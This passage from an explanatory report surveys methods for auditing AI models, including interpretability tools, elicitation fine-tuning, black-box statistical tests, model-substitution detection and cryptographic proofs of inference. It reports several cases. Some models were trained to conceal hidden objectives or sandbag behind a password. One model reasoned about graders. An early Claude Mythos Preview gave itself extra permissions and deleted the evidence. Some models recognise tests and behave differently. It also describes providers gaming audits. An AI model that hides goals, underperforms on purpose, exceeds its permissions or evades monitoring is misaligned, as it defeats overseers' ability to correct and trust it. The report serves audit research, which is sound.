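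A harder test used a model that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. It was trained to please the automated graders used in training and to conceal this. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words even when the model was asked to multiply 17 by 23, and they never appeared there for a comparison model. But the list consisted mostly of ordinary words such as "assistant" and "prompt", and the researchers knew which two words to count. An auditor who knew nothing about the objective could easily have overlooked them.

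The lens covers only concepts with a one-token name, and its lists are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so outsiders can at least try the method.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only find a property that the auditor has thought of and labelled. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that learns to copy a model's activations by way of a long list of features, with only a few active at a time:

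f = ReLU(Ea + b)

â = Df + c

The list f holds the strength of each feature, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

so a poor copy costs something, and so does every active feature. If a model has packed three features into two neurons, as in the earlier example of superposition, a successful autoencoder would recover the three directions. The auditor then collects the texts in which each feature is strongest and gives it a name based on what they have in common.

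If she finds a feature she would label "Halden products" that is active when the assistant recommends a medicine, she has a lead to test by ablation. If she finds no such feature, she can't conclude much. For a single feature with true strength s, the best value under the formula above is s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, a feature of strength 1 shrinks to 0.8 and one of strength 0.15 shrinks to zero. A faint preference for Halden might be lost this way too.

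The names auditors give to features are the more common source of error. The 20 texts that activate a feature most strongly may all mention Halden, even though the feature also responds, more weakly, to every expensive brand. An auditor who looked only at those 20 texts would give the feature the wrong name.

Two published results have lowered expectations for sparse autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes built from autoencoder features with ordinary probes. The autoencoder probes did better on some datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. Marks and colleagues found that the fastest team in their auditing exercise had used a sparse autoencoder successfully, but that a simpler search of the training data by similarity of meaning would have achieved the same result.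 They also found other uses of autoencoders that outperformed this search, so the method is still useful, mainly when the auditor doesn't yet know what to look for.

### Tracing a single answer

A list of features does not show how they produce an answer. *Circuit Tracing* introduces a method for this, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The steps are roughly as follows:

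1. Train a replacement model in which features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder, stand in for the neurons. Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million of them.
2. Run it on one prompt, and add an error term wherever it differs from the original model.
3. Calculate how much each active feature adds to later features and to the answer. The result is an attribution graph, a diagram with features as points and their effects as arrows.
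4. Remove weak arrows and group similar features.
5. Change these groups in the original model and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

Their first example is a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which the model completes with "Austin". The graph contained one path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and another directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, because the researchers had grouped and named the features before making any changes.

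The method often doesn't get this far. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. When the method fails, the mechanism is still there, somewhere in the error terms or in the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text and which the method copies from the original model without explaining. A graph can also mislead by containing a path that exists only in the replacement model, which is why step 5 matters.

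Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, later replicated and extended the work, so the evidence doesn't come from one company alone. But each graph explains only one answer to one prompt. An auditor looking for a preference for Halden would need to choose prompts that elicit it and trace many recommendations.

### Models that put activations into words

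Anthropic acknowledges in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that the results of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs are themselves complicated. A newer approach trains a language model to describe activations in ordinary sentences.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about activations. The auditor runs the suspect model on a prompt and saves its activations. She then gives the oracle a question with a row of placeholder tokens in front of it, and the software adds one saved activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

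h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The second term has the same length as h, so strong and weak activations get equal weight. The auditor might ask the oracle, "Which company does this model prefer?" The oracle learned to answer from about a million examples with known answers, such as questions about a system prompt or about the words that came before or after. Training took only ten hours on one high-end processor for a model with 8 billion weights.

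Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on 20 models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, against 4% for the best earlier method based on the model's internals. On models that follow a coded instruction without revealing it, the oracle was right 59% of the time, against 52%. Because it got the secret word wrong in about four cases out of five, it can only suggest what to check next. It also had no training in expressing uncertainty, so it often gives a definite answer when it is guessing.

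*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that a correct answer may also come from an oracle reconstructing the input text from the activations and answering from that, in which case the auditor would do better to read the text. Karvonen and colleagues tested for this by training models on facts about invented people, then giving them only a name. The oracles gave the right favourite food, drink or sport about 14% of the time for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. An untrained version was right about 5% of the time on the open models. The trained oracles were therefore recovering information that was in the weights but not in the prompt, though not reliably.

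Natural language autoencoders, introduced by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, need no question. One model, V, describes an activation in words, and a second model, R, tries to recalculate the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the error

‖h − R(V(h))‖²

so V has to write something that pins the activation down.

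Anthropic already uses natural language autoencoders in audits. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, mention that researchers using them during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 found cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview gave itself extra permissions on a computer and then deleted the evidence. The autoencoder's descriptions of its activations characterized this as an attempt to avoid detection. The Opus 4.8 finding seems more valuable because nobody could have got it from the transcript, whereas Mythos Preview's deletion was visible anyway and the autoencoder added a claim about motive.

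These tools have done worst on claims about motives and causes. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a test in which a predictor had to say whether a certain change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. None of three tools that read activations improved on predictions from the transcript alone, even after an AI model spent a night optimising how the predictor used them. When the change did alter the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions explicitly named it as the cause in only 0.6% of cases. The same kinds of tools had clearly helped with models trained to have one narrow quirk.

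The training goal explains part of this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a description earns a full reward if it lets R pick out the right activation, even if it says nothing about why the model behaves as it does. Bazzani and Mossing note that V could earn the reward by repeating the text that produced the activation. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) adds that even a close copy of the activations may not reproduce the model's behaviour.

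More training doesn't fix this. Bazzani and Mossing tracked several skills while training autoencoders for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. All the skills improved at first, but then the descriptions got worse at revealing the period of a historical text and the methods the model used in mathematics, even while the reconstruction error kept falling. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that longer training made descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also added more unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the false claims by rewarding true ones in a short final stage of training, but rewarding them throughout training made the descriptions vague.

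### Fine-tuning to bring out an ability

A model may be able to do something it doesn't do in a test. An auditor with the weights can check for this without understanding them. She makes a copy of the model, trains it on a few good solutions to the task, and tests the copy. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues tried this on models they had trained to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. A few good demonstrations were often enough to restore the full ability without the password.

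If the score jumps, the training may have taught the ability instead of revealing it. To check, the auditor can train a comparable model that she has no reason to suspect on the same examples. Suppose 50 solved chemistry problems raise the suspect model's score from 5% to 70%. If the same problems raise the comparison model's score to only 8%, the suspect model must have had most of the ability already. If the suspect model's score stays low after training, the ability is probably missing, unless the examples were poor or the training was too short.

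Fine-tuning helps less with the claim about Halden, because it changes the weights and the fine-tuned copy may no longer have the goal the auditor was looking for.

### Systems that people can read from the start

Another approach is to build systems that don't need these tools. Rudin's rule lists do this for tables of data, though finding a good list takes computing time and knowledge of the subject. But nobody knows how to write a chatbot as a short list of rules.

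In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models with most of the weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For simple tasks, they could then remove almost all of the model and interpret what was left. When a model had to close a piece of text with the right kind of quotation mark, for example, one part detected the opening mark, another recorded whether it was single or double, and a third copied this to the end. Making the weights sparser made the models worse at predicting text. Larger models recovered some of the loss, but the researchers struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and leading models have many thousands of times more.

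Reducing a network to a small circuit can also mislead an auditor. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) calls a circuit faithful if disabling every connection outside it doesn't change the model's performance on the task. A commenter on the LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* points out that in a large network almost any small circuit can seem faithful, because the disabled parts may cancel out. Suppose five parts of a network add +4, +3, +1, −3 and −1 to an answer, for a total of 4. Disabling the parts worth +4, −3 and −1 leaves 3 + 1 = 4, so the other two look like the whole mechanism, although the largest contributor is missing. The commenter suggests disabling parts at random instead. If only the part worth +4 were disabled, the total would fall to 0, showing that the circuit had left out a part that matters.

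### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification produces a mathematical proof that a network has a certain property for every input in some range. Take a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 and the output

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

and suppose the owner claims that y never exceeds 1. A quick method tracks the range of each part. Both differences lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU gives something between 0 and 1, and the sum is at most 2. This is true but too weak to prove the claim. The quick method ignores the fact that the two ReLUs can't both be large at once.

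An exact method handles the cases separately. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second ReLU is zero and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. Otherwise y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. Unlike a probe or lens, this method proves the claim for infinitely many inputs, and an auditor can check the proof without trusting the owner.

The number of cases can double with every extra ReLU. Good programs rule out most combinations early, which is how Katz and colleagues checked their aircraft networks, but the exact method has not worked on networks anywhere near the size of a language model. The auditor would also have to turn "favours Halden" into a formula. She could define a narrower property, such as that swapping the maker's name in any of 10,000 listed questions never changes the recommendation. But she could check that property by running the model on all the listed questions, and it would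 not cover any others.

### Certificates and leads

Researchers disagree about whether methods like these could ever certify that a language model is safe or can only show an auditor where to look. Marks and colleagues see initial evidence that audits could one day give "positive assurances" about an AI system, because three of the four teams in their exercise found the planted objective. Gurnee and colleagues are more cautious about their own tool. They do not claim that monitoring the lens would be sufficient, because a model might carry out a well-practised bad behaviour without using the directions that the lens reads.

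The hopeful view has a reasonable model in medicine, where doctors rely on tests that nobody considers perfect. If researchers plant objectives in many models and count how often an audit finds them, they can calculate what a clean result is worth. Let p be the chance, before the audit, that a model has a hidden objective, and d the share of such objectives that the audit finds. If the audit never raises a false alarm, the chance that remains after a clean result is

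p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

With p = 10% and d = 80%, this comes to about 2%. A regulator might well accept that for some uses.

The estimate of d comes from planted objectives. Marks and colleagues admit that their model relied on invented facts stated outright in a small part of its training data, which may have made the objective unrealistically easy to find. An objective that arose by accident, from many small influences in training, might leave no such trace. Nobody has a collection of models with known accidental objectives, so nobody can measure d for these cases, which matter most. If d is 20% for them, the remaining chance is about 8%, and the audit has hardly changed it.

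Hints also improve the published results. In *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, one team trained pairs of image networks in which one network had a hidden harmful behaviour, and another team had to identify that network. With hints, the best method was right every time. For language models, the auditors also found that effective methods needed a hint about the kind of behaviour. An auditor with a specific suspicion can work with such methods, but a certificate would have to cover behaviours that nobody has suspected.

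A certificate would also give owners a reason to train their models to earn it. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when interrupted, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" then appeared in the lens even when nobody interrupted it. The model's behaviour also improved. Its average dishonesty score on one test fell from 0.25 to 0.07, then rose to 0.22 when the researchers removed the directions for these words. But a company that trained directly for a reassuring readout might produce a model that shows these words without being more honest.

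For now, the sceptics have the stronger case on certification, at least for a claim as broad as "the model has no hidden objective". But a lead from the tool can result in a finding that doesn't depend on the tool. If the lens makes the auditor suspicious of Halden and she then finds 50 questions where changing only the maker's name changes the recommendation, anyone who can run the model can repeat those tests.

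## Auditing a model through its public interface

Many outside auditors have only black-box access, and some people think this is enough. According to Casper and colleagues, Google claimed while lobbying on the European Union's AI Act in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. They call the claim unsubstantiated. Philosophers of science have a more careful argument for a similar view.

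### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

A computer simulation of an epidemic takes far more steps than any person could check, so scientists need some other basis for believing its results. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) draw on the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to a reliable espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine, unlike a lucky cup from a bad one, makes another good cup tomorrow more likely.

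Their argument, which they call computational reliabilism, runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is justified in believing a result if a reliable process produced it.
2. People can find out that a process is reliable from evidence outside it, without following its steps.
3. Therefore people can be justified in believing the results of a process that they can't follow.

Durán and Formanek list four sources of such evidence. Verification and validation check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements. Robustness analysis checks whether different models give similar results, as when researchers compared two separately designed simulations of a flu epidemic in Italy. The other two sources are the past successes and failures of similar methods, and expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider rather weak by itself. Unlike Goldman, they want scientists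 to show that each source is reliable too, though they admit they can't say where this chain of checks ends.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the argument to machine learning and warns against relying on accuracy alone. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network to sort more than 1,850 identity photos into "criminal" and "non-criminal", and it reached an AUROC of 0.954. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the first version had apparently picked up a real pattern in the photos. Durán argues that the network's performance still gives no reason to believe that a particular person is a criminal, because crime depends on laws and social conditions that a face does not show.

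The argument addresses the problem of architectural opacity better than the problem of withheld access. An auditor who accepts it doesn't have to understand the network, but she still needs evidence that the network is reliable, and the owner holds much of that evidence. She can't check whether the code does what its designers intended without seeing it, or judge the experts' choices without knowing what they were. Through a public interface, she can do little more than check whether the model's answers are correct.

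### Representative tests and unchanged models

How far a test result applies depends on which cases the auditor tests. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) equates the chance that a model's output gives its user a true belief with the model's accuracy "over the relevant set of situations". Suppose a medical assistant gives wrong advice to 2% of working-age patients and 20% of retired ones. If 5% of the test questions come from retired patients, the auditor will measure an error rate of about 2.9%. In a clinic where 40% of the patients are retired, the same assistant will have an error rate of 9.2%.

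Such mismatches are common. *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (2021) quotes the view that the assumption of matching data is "perhaps more often incorrect than correct". Grote, Genin and Sullivan observe in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that models often do very well under training conditions and then fail in unexpected ways in real use. Durán accepts that a system may be reliable only locally and cites IBM's Watson for Oncology as an example. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its cancer treatment recommendations matched or came close to those of local doctors.

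In *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, Hatherley (2025) adds that there may be no obviously correct group to test on. A system could beat doctors across a whole country but do worse than them in one town, or for patients with one disease, so whether to trust the system or the doctor would depend on the group.

Hatherley is also concerned that models change. A doctor might enter the same symptoms and history for two patients, one before an update and one after it, and get two different diagnoses. The later one isn't necessarily better, because new training data sometimes lowers a model's overall accuracy, or its accuracy for the group it serves worst. Two hospitals that update their copies separately can also get different diagnoses from the same information on the same day.

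These objections limit computational reliabilism without refuting it. Testing can justify trust in a particular version for a particular kind of use, so an owner who relies on test results should state which version and kind of use were tested. A customer then needs to know whether the service still runs that version.

### How many queries an auditor needs

Suppose a bank uses a model to approve loans, and an auditor wants to compare its approval rates for two groups. She sends n invented applications for each group. If both rates are near p, the margin of error for the difference, at 95% confidence, is

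1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

When approval rates are near one half, estimating the difference between two groups' rates to within 3 percentage points requires about 2,135 applications per group. If the model then approves 52% of one group and 48% of the other, the true difference is probably between 1 and 7 points. A margin of 1.5 points would require four times as many applications. If approval rates were near 10%, about 770 applications per group would be enough for the 3-point margin.

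Casper and colleagues point out that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have biases in its reasoning. For example, a model might reject women but not men for having worked part-time, yet approve both at equal rates because it is stricter with men about debt.

To look for rare failures, the auditor can test the model on questions drawn at random from typical use. If all n answers are acceptable, she can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 3,000 questions, that limit is about 0.1%, so a service that answers 10 million questions a day could still fail up to about 10,000 times a day. If one of the 3,000 answers is bad, the limit rises to about 0.16%.

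Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about 3 million answers without a failure. The auditor could probably afford to send that many questions, but somebody has to mark the answers. At a minute each, this would take 50,000 hours, or 25 people working for a year. Another AI model could do the marking, but if it wrongly flagged 1% of good answers, people would have to review 30,000 false alarms.

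An auditor can find failures much faster by searching for them. She can write trick questions herself, or let a program vary a question repeatedly and keep the versions that bring the model closest to failing. She can also develop an attack on an open model, where she has the weights, and try it on the closed one. All of these work with black-box access. But a search that finds nothing doesn't give her a failure rate, because the questions weren't a random sample.

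An auditor can use queries to find evidence of a hidden objective if she already suspects what it is. To check whether the medical assistant favours the drug company Halden, she could send 500 pairs of questions that differ only in which product carries Halden's name. Random token choice will change some recommendations, but if the name doesn't matter, these changes should go in both directions about equally often. Suppose 52 recommendations change, 40 towards the product labelled Halden and 12 away from it. The probability of a result at least this skewed towards Halden by chance is less than one in 10,000. She has detected the preference without seeing the model's weights, though the same method would miss a preference that nobody thought to test.

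### Is this the model that the company tested?

The simplest way to identify a model is to ask it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* and found that models usually gave only a family name and a developer. When asked about size or compression, they gave the right answer less than 5% of the time. A system prompt describing a model as Llama, made by Meta, often made it claim to be Llama.

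Test scores don't help much either in distinguishing a model from a compressed copy. Cai and colleagues compared models with copies that stored each weight in 8 bits. One version of Llama scored 78.2% on a multiple-choice test, and its compressed copy scored 77.8%. Gemma's compressed copy scored very slightly higher than the original. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style had distinguished model families with about 98% accuracy in earlier work, but they did no better than guessing at telling an original from its compressed copy.

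Better methods compare the service's answers with those of a reference copy, which is the claimed model run by the auditor herself. The auditor has to compare the overall pattern of answers, because comparing them word by word doesn't work even with random token choice switched off. Across 100 questions, Cai and colleagues found that the outputs of commercial services never exactly matched those of their own copies, probably because of small differences in hardware and software.

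One such method, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced as model equality testing, measures how similar the answers are. It counts the positions at which two answers have the same token and calculates

similarity within the service's answers + similarity within the reference answers − 2 × similarity between the two sets

Suppose two answers from the same set match at 12 positions on average, but answers from different sets match at 9. The result is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6, while identical models should give about zero. To check whether a 6 could arise by chance, a program shuffles all the answers between the two sets many times and counts how often the result is at least 6.

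In Cai and colleagues' experiments, this test rarely detected compression in smaller models. It did better with larger ones, but when only 20% of the answers came from the compressed copy, it flagged the service barely more often than it would have flagged an honest one. A provider could therefore save money by using a compressed copy for a fifth of its traffic, with little risk of being caught by this test.

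*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a more sensitive test. The auditor asks the service 100 ordinary questions once each, and asks the reference copy each one 100 times. She then scores every answer by how far down its tokens fall in the reference copy's list of likely tokens. If the service's answer to a question scores higher than 73 of the 100 reference answers, its rank is 0.73. If the models are the same, the 100 ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a standard statistical test checks whether they do.

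Averaged over all possible shares of substituted answers, this test detected a 4-bit copy of Gemma in 39% of trials, compared with 21% for the similarity test. It detected 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral in about 5% of trials, the rate expected from false alarms alone. Its average detection rate was much higher, between 86% and 90%, for a hidden system prompt that removed a model's safety restrictions.

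When Zhu and colleagues tested commercial services, their test flagged Llama at two providers in 96% and 99% of trials. This shows that the answers differed from the reference copy's, but not why. The similarity test flagged one provider's Mistral model every time because its answers lacked a leading space.

### Allowing for honest differences

In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) try to distinguish model substitution from harmless differences in settings. Honest providers choose their own temperatures, repetition penalties and default system prompts, often without documenting them. These choices affect all answers in similar ways, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that the claimed model would be very unlikely to write.

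The auditor sends 200 questions and uses her reference copy to score each answer:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Here sₜ measures how unlikely the token at position t is under the reference copy, Hₜ is the average value expected at that position, and σₜ² is the variance. If an answer's sₜ values total 58, the expected total is 40, and the square root of the total variance is 5, then z = 3.6. The software adjusts the temperature in the calculation until the scores balance around zero, which removes much of the effect of the provider's settings. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. The auditor flags a problem if this count is higher than the reference copy normally produces under any of 16 to 19 legitimate settings. In the experiments, the limit was between five and eight answers out of 200.

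Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 services that appeared to be honest, and the test falsely flagged each one in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. When a cheaper model wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experiments. On the same short answers, the two older tests never detected the main substitutes at this rate once the researchers had adjusted them to tolerate the same honest settings. An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes of computing on one processor.

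| Test | Queries per audit | False alarms | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of answers, as Zhu and colleagues ran it | 100 | 5% by design, 8–14% for the same model on another processor | 8-bit copies |
| Rank-based test of Zhu and colleagues | 100 | 5% by design, 6–9% for the same model on another processor | 8-bit copies |
| API-TAIL | 200 | At most 6.9% for any of 26 services | Compressed copies and some earlier versions |

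The last test is the best of the three for a customer who suspects that a provider sometimes uses another model. But the researchers work for a company, TokenRhythm Technologies, and tested their own method on mixtures they had made themselves. The test also failed in one important case, when the substitute was the previous version of the same model, as served by its developer. It caught this substitution at most 7% of the time on long answers, even with 400 queries and a quarter of the answers substituted.

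Verifying the claim "this is the model we tested" also requires a stricter test than the one Mei and colleagues use. They count compressed weights among the honest settings, so their method is designed to accept some changes that could matter to a hospital. But it usually flagged a provider that openly added its own system prompt, even though the weights may have been exactly as advertised.

### When there is no reference copy

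All three tests require the claimed model's weights, which the auditor can download if the model is open, but most leading models are not. Output probabilities would be a stronger signal than text, but the auditor would also need a reference copy of the model to know what they should be. Owners can also stop providing these probabilities. Cai and colleagues mention that several large providers removed or restricted a setting after researchers showed it could reveal the model's full output probabilities.

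An auditor without a reference copy can still compare a service's current answers with its earlier ones. A regulator might attend a company's safety tests in March, save the answers to 2,000 further questions, and send the same questions again in June. A clear difference would show that something had changed, but it could be the weights, the system prompt or the temperature. A small change might go undetected. The comparison also assumes that the company was running the right model in March, which the regulator can't confirm from the answers. Secure hardware that attests which file a server is running could provide that confirmation, if the company agreed to use it.

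### Was this record in the training data?

Membership inference tries to find out whether a model trained on a particular record by measuring how familiar the record seems. A hospital that suspects a company of using its patient letters could proceed like this:

1. Collect the suspected letters, and similar letters that the company cannot have had.
2. Measure how well the model predicts each letter. The usual measure is the loss, L = −(1/n) Σ log pₜ, where pₜ is the probability the model gave to the actual token at position t. A lower loss means a better prediction.
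3. Subtract this from the loss of another model that has not seen any of the letters, because some letters are easy for any model to predict.
4. Choose a cutoff that only 5% of the letters from outside the training data exceed.
5. Count how many of the suspected letters exceed it.

If a letter has a loss of 2.1 in the suspect model and 2.6 in the other one, the difference of 0.5 exceeds a cutoff of 0.45, so the letter counts as a hit. Step 2 requires probabilities, so it goes beyond black-box access. With text alone, the hospital could use a cruder test: give the model the opening of a letter many times and measure how closely the continuations resemble the rest of the letter.

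A hit for one letter is weak evidence. Suppose the test flags 30% of letters that were in the training data and 5% of those that were not, and the hospital had thought there was a 10% chance that the company used the letter. After a hit, the chance is

0.1 × 0.3 / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 40%

Even these figures overstate how well such methods work on many language models. In 2024 Michael Duan and colleagues tried several methods on models whose training data is public and found that most did barely better than guessing. A model trained on a record only once, among billions of others, may retain little trace of it.

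Testing many letters together helps only if the comparison letters are similar to the suspected ones. If 8% of 1,000 suspected letters exceed the cutoff, compared with the expected 5%, chance is an unlikely explanation. But the suspected letters might be older, or follow a standard form that the model learned from other hospitals. To rule this out, the hospital would need to know how the same model would have scored these letters without training on them, but no such version of the model exists. Jie Zhang and colleagues made this argument in 2024 and concluded that ordinary membership inference cannot prove that a model trained on someone's data.

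A hospital that plans ahead can avoid the problem. It could write 1,000 versions of a meaningless sentence, choose one at random, and hide it in its letters. It could then check whether a model assigns that version a higher probability than the 999 others. A model that wasn't trained on the letters would have only a one in 1,000 chance of doing so, because the version was chosen at random. This doesn't help with letters that leaked before they were marked.

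### Text that a model repeats word for word

Sometimes a model reproduces part of its training data exactly, which can be much stronger evidence than a low loss that it was trained on that text. Suppose a hospital gives a model the first half of a patient's letter and the model completes it, including a random ten-digit patient number. A guess would have a one in 10 billion chance of being right, so even if the hospital had tried 1,000 times, the chance of getting the number by luck would be one in 10 million.

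The hospital still has to rule out other explanations. It must check that the number was not in the part of the letter it gave the model, and that the service did not find the letter through a web search while answering. If the letter had also been on a public website, the result would show that the model had learned the text, but not that the company had taken it from the hospital.

In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested whether the small language model GPT-2 would reproduce its training data. They generated a large amount of text, selected 1,800 passages that looked memorised, and confirmed that 604 of them came from the training data. Some contained people's names and contact details. The researchers needed OpenAI's help to check the passages because the company had kept the dataset private. A hospital checking whether a model had memorised its letters would not need such help,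 because it already has the letters.

If a model fails to reproduce a letter from a set of records, this is weak evidence that it wasn't trained on them, because models memorise only part of their training data and an output filter may block long quotations. An outsider who can only query the model can therefore sometimes disprove the claim that it wasn't trained on the records, but can't verify it.

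### When auditors get different answers

All these methods assume that the service treats the auditor like any other user. An owner can often recognise her by her account or her questions, and could give her a better model, a stricter filter or more computing time. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that sends familiar test questions to the advertised model and everything else to a cheaper one, so it would pass every test that used those questions.

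Zhu and colleagues reduce this risk by using real conversations as test questions and sending each one only once. They haven't tested their method against a provider that knows exactly how it works. An auditor can also ask ordinary customers to send the same questions from their accounts, then compare the answers they get with hers. This needs no reference copy. By the earlier calculation, about 2,135 questions from each side would reveal whether the refusal rates differ by more than about 3 points. If they do, she knows the accounts receive different treatment, though the cause could be harmless, such as a customer's language setting.

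A model may also behave differently in tests even if its owner hasn't arranged it, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the blackmail experiment. Using ordinary accounts doesn't solve this, because the question itself can reveal that it's a test. Suppose a model recognises 80% of an auditor's 3,000 questions as tests and behaves perfectly on those. Only the other 600 test its normal behaviour, so if the auditor finds no failures, she can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 0.5%, rather than 0.1%. In practice she can't make this correction, because she can't tell from the answers which questions the model recognised.

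## Proofs and secure hardware that check a model without revealing it

Cryptography and secure hardware let an owner prove certain facts about a model's weights without revealing the weights, so the auditor doesn't need a reference copy. For example, an auditor might test a medical assistant in March, and in June a hospital that bought it might want to check that the service still runs the same weights.

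### Commitments

A cryptographic hash function H turns a file of any size into a short code. The widely used function SHA-256 always produces 256 bits. Changing a single weight gives a completely different code, and the best known general method of finding two files with the same code takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. The owner can therefore publish

c = H(W)

as a commitment to the weights W. Anyone who later receives a file can compute its code and see whether it matches.

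Hashing alone may not hide a short or predictable text, because someone could guess the text, hash the guess and compare the codes. A competitor could check a guess at a company's system prompt this way. To prevent this, the owner adds a long random number to the text before hashing it, and reveals the number only to people allowed to see the text.

To reveal one part of a file and keep the rest secret, the owner can split the file into pieces, hash each piece, and then repeatedly hash the resulting codes in pairs until one code remains. This structure is called a Merkle tree, and the last code is the commitment. To show that a piece belongs to a file of about a million pieces, the owner reveals that piece and 20 codes from the tree.

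A commitment doesn't show that the company uses the committed file. The company could publish the code of a good model and answer the hospital's questions with a cheaper model. It could also give the auditor one code and the hospital another, so both should read the code from a public log that nobody can edit.

### Proving that an answer came from the committed weights

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. The company has to prove that it has weights W for which

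H(W) = c and F(W, x, r) = y

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, F is the model's calculation, and r is the random number that determines which tokens the software draws. The hospital knows everything except W.

These proofs rely on the fact that checking a calculation can be much cheaper than repeating it. A language model spends most of its effort multiplying large tables of numbers. For example, multiplying the table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the table with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) gives the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Someone who claims that the last number is 51 can be caught with two random numbers, say 3 and 5:

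1. Multiplying the second table by (3, 5) gives (45, 61).
2. Multiplying the first table by this result gives (167, 379).
3. Multiplying the claimed product by (3, 5) should also give (167, 379), but the false one gives (167, 384).

For tables with 5,000 rows and columns, this check takes about 75 million multiplications instead of 125 billion. The claimant must fix the answer before seeing the random numbers. Otherwise, someone who knew the numbers would be 3 and 5 could claim that the second row is (48, 47), which is wrong but also gives 379.

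In a zero-knowledge proof, the hospital can't see the tables, so the owner first commits to the weights and the intermediate results, then shows that the committed values pass similar random checks. The software derives the random numbers from a hash of the commitments, so the owner can't choose them and anyone can check the proof later. The proof also has to hide the few values that the checks would otherwise reveal.

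Leaving out that last step would eventually expose a private model. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a proof system that omits it and is therefore meant for models with public weights. For each part of the weights, each proof reveals 153 of about 4.2 million groups of encoded values. The encoding makes it possible to reconstruct everything from half of the groups, so about 19,000 proofs would reveal the whole model.

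The choice of the random number r matters too, because an owner that wanted to promote the drug company Halden could generate 20 answers with different values of r and send one that recommends a Halden product. If each answer had a 10% chance of doing so, the owner would find at least one about 88% of the time, and it would still have come from the committed weights. Sable prevents this by calculating r from the prompt, the commitment and a number that the customer chooses.

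### What the proofs cost

Until recently, these proofs were far too slow for large models. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, which it tested on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a model that has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion of them per token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), one H100 graphics processor (GPU) can prove about 110 tokens per second, after a 39-minute preparation that covers roughly 16 million requests.

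The table compares it with Sable and with zkLLM, an earlier system whose speed *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured:

| System | Model | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 388 s for one inference | 2.4 s | 0.18 MB |
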